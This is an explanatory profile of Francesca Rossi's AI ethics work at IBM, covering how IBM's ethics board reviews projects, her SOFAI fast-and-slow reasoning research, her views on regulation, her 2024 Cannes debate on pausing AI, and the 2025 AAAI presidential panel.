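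In February 2025, shortly before Smith succeeded Rossi, AAAI gave Stuart Russell its award for AI that benefits humanity. It cited "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety", according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 award winners* (2025).

The award came during Rossi's term, and the conference has its own organizers, so none of this is good evidence of what Smith thinks. But it shows that AI safety had become a normal subject at AAAI, 16 years after the Asilomar panel suggested reassuring the public about it.

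## What does Rossi's AI ethics work consist of, and what is her view of slowing AI down?

Rossi co-chairs the IBM board that rules on ethically doubtful technology projects, and she leads research on AI systems that combine quick and careful decision-making. She wants governments to regulate AI products but opposes restrictions on AI research.

### Rossi's post at IBM

Rossi became IBM's AI Ethics Global Leader when she joined the company in 2015. She began by gathering 40 colleagues and eventually set up an internal ethics board, according to Fortune (2021). IBM dates the board's mandate to 2019, but *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews, dates the board's creation to 2018.

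Her title is now Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, according to the top of her IBM Research staff profile, *Francesca Rossi*, but the biography underneath still gives the old one. The AI Ethics Board is now called the Responsible Technology Board, and IBM now mentions quantum computing as part of the board's mission. The board was already discussing brain-computer implants in 2021, so the new name probably doesn't mark a big change of direction.

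In her written evidence to the Italian parliament, *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all’Intelligenza Artificiale*, Rossi (2023) described the job as putting IBM's principles into practice in every division. Besides the board, this includes staff training, guidelines for developers, risk assessment, and partnerships with universities and other companies.

### How a project reaches the board

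The board consists of senior managers from across IBM, including research, marketing, products and legal affairs, and had about 20 members in 2021. In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), Rossi said that the members are the top people in their divisions, so they can carry out the board's decisions there. Her co-chair at the time was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and is now Betsy Greytok.

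Each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who review proposals first. According to IBM (2024), they deal with the risks themselves where they can and forward other projects to the board. The reviewers consider what data the technology uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it to cause harm. They then set conditions, which IBM calls guardrails.

Suppose an IBM unit wants to sell a hospital a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. A focal point might approve it for sending reminders, but refer it to the board if the hospital also wanted to give those patients' slots away.

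The board can also consider IBM's own use of AI. Jon Lester, a vice president for HR technology, presented to the board several times before joining it. In comments published by IBM, he said that humans would continue to make decisions about humans and AI would only inform those decisions.

The board can also reject a project. Rossi told the Carnegie Council that the board makes "all the decisions about AI ethics", but she and Montgomery wrote in an article for IBM that a Policy Advisory Committee of senior global leaders oversees the board and helps decide how much risk IBM will tolerate. This committee could presumably overrule the board, though they didn't mention any case of it doing so.

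### A request the board refused

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to customize its face-recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that the board declined. It concluded that manual checks would be good enough and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep photos in an AI database.

The board seems to have compared the project with a low-tech alternative, as well as asking whether the technology would work. This is sensible, because a system that detects masks perfectly could still be a bad idea if a person at the door can do the same job without storing anyone's face.

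The refusal is public because Montgomery chose to talk about it. Reuters didn't name the client, say how much money IBM gave up or describe what Rossi argued. The timing is also a little unclear. Reuters reported that IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service six months later, but IBM's chief executive told Congress about it on June 8, 2020, and the pandemic hadn't started six months before that. Either the gap was shorter or Reuters meant a later announcement. This is too little evidence to conclude that the refusal led IBM to withdraw the service.

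### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm that the board exists, who some of its members are and what procedure IBM says it follows, but not how often it rejects a project. IBM's 2024 report on the board's first five years includes figures for suppliers trained in technology ethics (more than 600) and AI risks cataloged (more than 60), but none for projects the board reviewed, changed or rejected. The fever-detection case could therefore be typical or one of very few refusals.

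IBM's wider record on face recognition is also hard to judge from outside. Its June 2020 announcement covered only "general purpose" face recognition. The digital rights group EDRi sent the company fifteen questions, including what "general purpose" meant and which contracts IBM would stop. According to EDRi's *IBM's facial recognition*, IBM's chief privacy officer replied with one page that answered none of them.

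The definition became important in 2023, when IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a platform that would let police and immigration officials match people's fingerprints and photos against a database. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM itself had described this "one-to-many" face matching in September 2020 as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance. An IBM spokesman denied that the contract conflicted with the 2020 commitments. He said the platform would help identify suspects and couldn't take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

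There is a real difference between identifying a suspect from a photo and scanning a crowd, but nobody could have told from the 2020 announcement that IBM would distinguish between them. Wilding's article doesn't mention the ethics board, so we don't know whether the board reviewed the contract or whether Rossi supported it.

The most detailed outside account is a 2021 case study by the World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University, which was part of a series meant to share best practices and wasn't an audit. In *Responsible Use of Technology*, a summary of the case study, Ganapini (2021) praised IBM but argued that private companies can be fully trustworthy only alongside independent oversight, clear laws and an informed public. She disclosed that she was working with a research team led by Rossi, which makes her call for outside oversight a bit more telling. Jascha Galaski of the Civil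 Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that company committees might be better than any other solution if they became truly transparent and independent, but he didn't think this was realistic.

IBM also sells software for AI governance, which now includes the board's catalog of risks. So IBM has commercial reasons both to avoid scandals and to advertise its board. Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". Here they defend careful development, but not a slower pace overall.

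### Fast and slow AI

Rossi's main research project borrows from a theory that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. In this theory, people make most decisions by fast, intuitive thinking and save slow, deliberate thinking for harder ones. In *Interview with Francesca Rossi* (Rafai, 2024), Rossi gave the example of learning to drive, which takes a lot of attention at first and almost none after a while.

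Her team's design is called SOFAI, for Slow and Fast AI. It has fast solvers that use past experience, slow solvers that reason about the problem, and a "metacognitive" component that chooses between them. A fast solver always runs first and gives an answer with a confidence level. If that level is high enough, the metacognitive component normally accepts the answer. Otherwise, it estimates whether a slow solver would improve the answer enough to justify the extra time.

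In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tried this on a nine-by-nine grid. The program had to reach a goal square, and it lost 4 points for each move and 50 each time it broke a rule, such as by entering a forbidden square. At first it mostly used the slow solver. After about 450 of its 1,000 runs, it had enough experience to use the fast one more often. Overall, it scored better and took less time than either solver alone.

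*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that used a small IBM language model as the fast solver and a small DeepSeek model that reasons step by step as the slow one. One task was to color the 25 points of a graph with a limited number of colors so that no two connected points shared a color. The other was to fix a bug in a computer program.

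The fast model proposed an answer, and a checker looked for clashing colors or ran the program's tests. If the checker found mistakes, it described them and the fast model tried again. The slow model took over only if the fast one ran out of attempts or stopped improving.

| Problems solved | Combined system | Slow model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging, Python | 70% | 37% |
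| Debugging, C++ | 73% | 40% |

These differences are large, but the slow model on its own didn't get the checker's feedback. With that feedback, the fast model also beat the slow model without its help. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking answers and retrying than for combining two kinds of thinking. Both models were also small, so the gap could be quite different with today's best systems.

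### What this has to do with value alignment

The rules on the grid are a simple stand-in for the limits people want to put on an AI system. A system that can stop and reason when a quick answer looks risky should be better at respecting such limits. But a penalty doesn't rule out breaking a rule. With the numbers in the grid experiment, breaking one would be worthwhile if it saved 13 moves. For a rule like "don't injure anyone", people would want something much stricter.

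The checker is a bigger obstacle, because a program can count clashing colors exactly, but nobody has a similar test for whether refusing someone a loan was fair. Rossi told Rafai that there are many definitions of fairness, and that developers have to consult the communities their system will affect to find out which one is suitable.

Her team has also used the theory to design ways for AI to advise people. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes varying when a person sees the AI's recommendation. For example, a doctor who sees an AI diagnosis immediately will probably accept it. If she has to make her own diagnosis first, she will compare the two and think harder. The system could also ask whether she wants to see its diagnosis, which would make her consider how confident she is.

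The people who set up the system choose which values matter most, such as the quality of decisions, human control or learning on the job. In the paper's version, the machine shows its answer immediately only when it is very confident and has a better track record than the human. This could help keep people from trusting AI too much, one of the aims Rossi gave. However, it leaves the choice of values to whoever runs the system, and the paper acknowledges that such nudges could do harm, especially to children.

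### What Rossi wants from governments and companies

In her evidence to the Italian parliament on October 3, 2023, Rossi argued that laws on AI are necessary but not enough, because the technology changes much faster than legislation. She wanted companies to add their own training, risk assessments and internal rules, and to be open about what their systems can't do. She thought international standards and certification would help too. She also mentioned audits in the interview with Rafai.

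She told the parliament that laws should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. As an example, she argued that bias is hard to find and correct in a general-purpose model, because nobody knows yet what people will use the model for, but easier in a model for a specific job, such as screening loan applications.

This is a good argument about bias, but it works less well for some other risks. For instance, a general-purpose model that is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous before anyone has built a product with it.

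Her position is very close to IBM's, which is to regulate "AI risk and not AI algorithms" and to oppose a licensing system for AI. She gave the evidence as an IBM employee, so her own opinion is hard to separate from the company's. The risks she listed included discrimination, loss of privacy, false content, effects on jobs and democracy, and malicious use. She didn't mention extinction, but she called value alignment an open problem and asked for more research on it.

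Rossi wanted everyone from AI developers to civil society groups to help identify the risks of AI. She admitted that this might seem to slow technological progress, but she saw it as a faster way to reach the real goal, human progress.

### The debate in Cannes

At the World AI Cannes Festival in February 2024, Rossi debated Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, about slowing AI research. The institute had published the pause letter almost a year before. Wodecki (2024) reports in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that Brakel said humanity had already decided to handle some technologies with care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research.

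Rossi rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said nuclear weapons are one application of a wider technology, whereas AI can be applied in many ways, and that such analogies can be very frightening. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the analogy "ridiculous". He and Rossi didn't object to regulating products and deployments, but they thought restricting research could hinder efforts to make AI safer, and Rossi described AI research as "a tool to mitigate the risk of AI".

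Brakel replied that he was talking about a possible existential disaster, not a certain one. LeCun had complained that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does, but Brakel thought it had brought more attention to problems like bias and privacy. He pointed to the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with existing harms and also put requirements on systems above a certain level of computing power.

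Rossi was right that AI has many more uses than a bomb, but Brakel's example, at least in Wodecki's account, was nuclear research. Governments restrict some nuclear research even though nuclear physics has many peaceful uses, so having many uses doesn't exempt a technology from such limits.

Her point that people can't make AI safe without studying it is stronger, and Brakel doesn't seem to have answered it directly. But training a model larger than any before it is both an experiment and a way to make the next product, so it isn't obvious where it fits in Rossi's distinction between research and products. This was also the only kind of work that the pause letter called for labs to stop. Most safety research could continue during such a halt, though researchers would have to wait longer to study the newest systems.

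A World Economic Forum biography from before Rossi's AAAI presidency lists her on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, Brakel's organization. Her IBM Research profile still lists her there, but it may be out of date. Advisers don't have to agree with everything an organization publishes, so her place on the board is weak evidence of what she thought of the pause letter.

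### The 2025 presidential panel

As AAAI president, Rossi chaired a panel on the future of AI research, which published its report in March 2025. Its members included Gil, Selman, Stuart Russell and Michael Wooldridge. The panel also surveyed others in the field to get some idea of their views. AAAI has since held more presidential panel discussions on video, including one on AI and scientific integrity that AIhub posted in July 2026.

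In the chapter on ethics and safety, the panel argued that the risks had become more urgent and more closely connected, and that neither technical safeguards nor regulation was good enough yet. It singled out AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons as threats needing immediate attention.

According to the chapter on AGI, the term has no formal definition and researchers have no agreed test for it. The chapter also includes the survey's best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, but some may not have answered this question.

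In another result, closer to the argument in Cannes, about 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Most respondents therefore agreed with Rossi that the research should continue. But "full" control is a very demanding condition, and someone could reject such a halt and still support a six-month pause.

All these answers date from before March 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also found that they usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and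 optimization.

The 76% could still be right, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, and companies have improved their training methods as well as making models bigger. But the respondents were judging much weaker systems, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers would say now.
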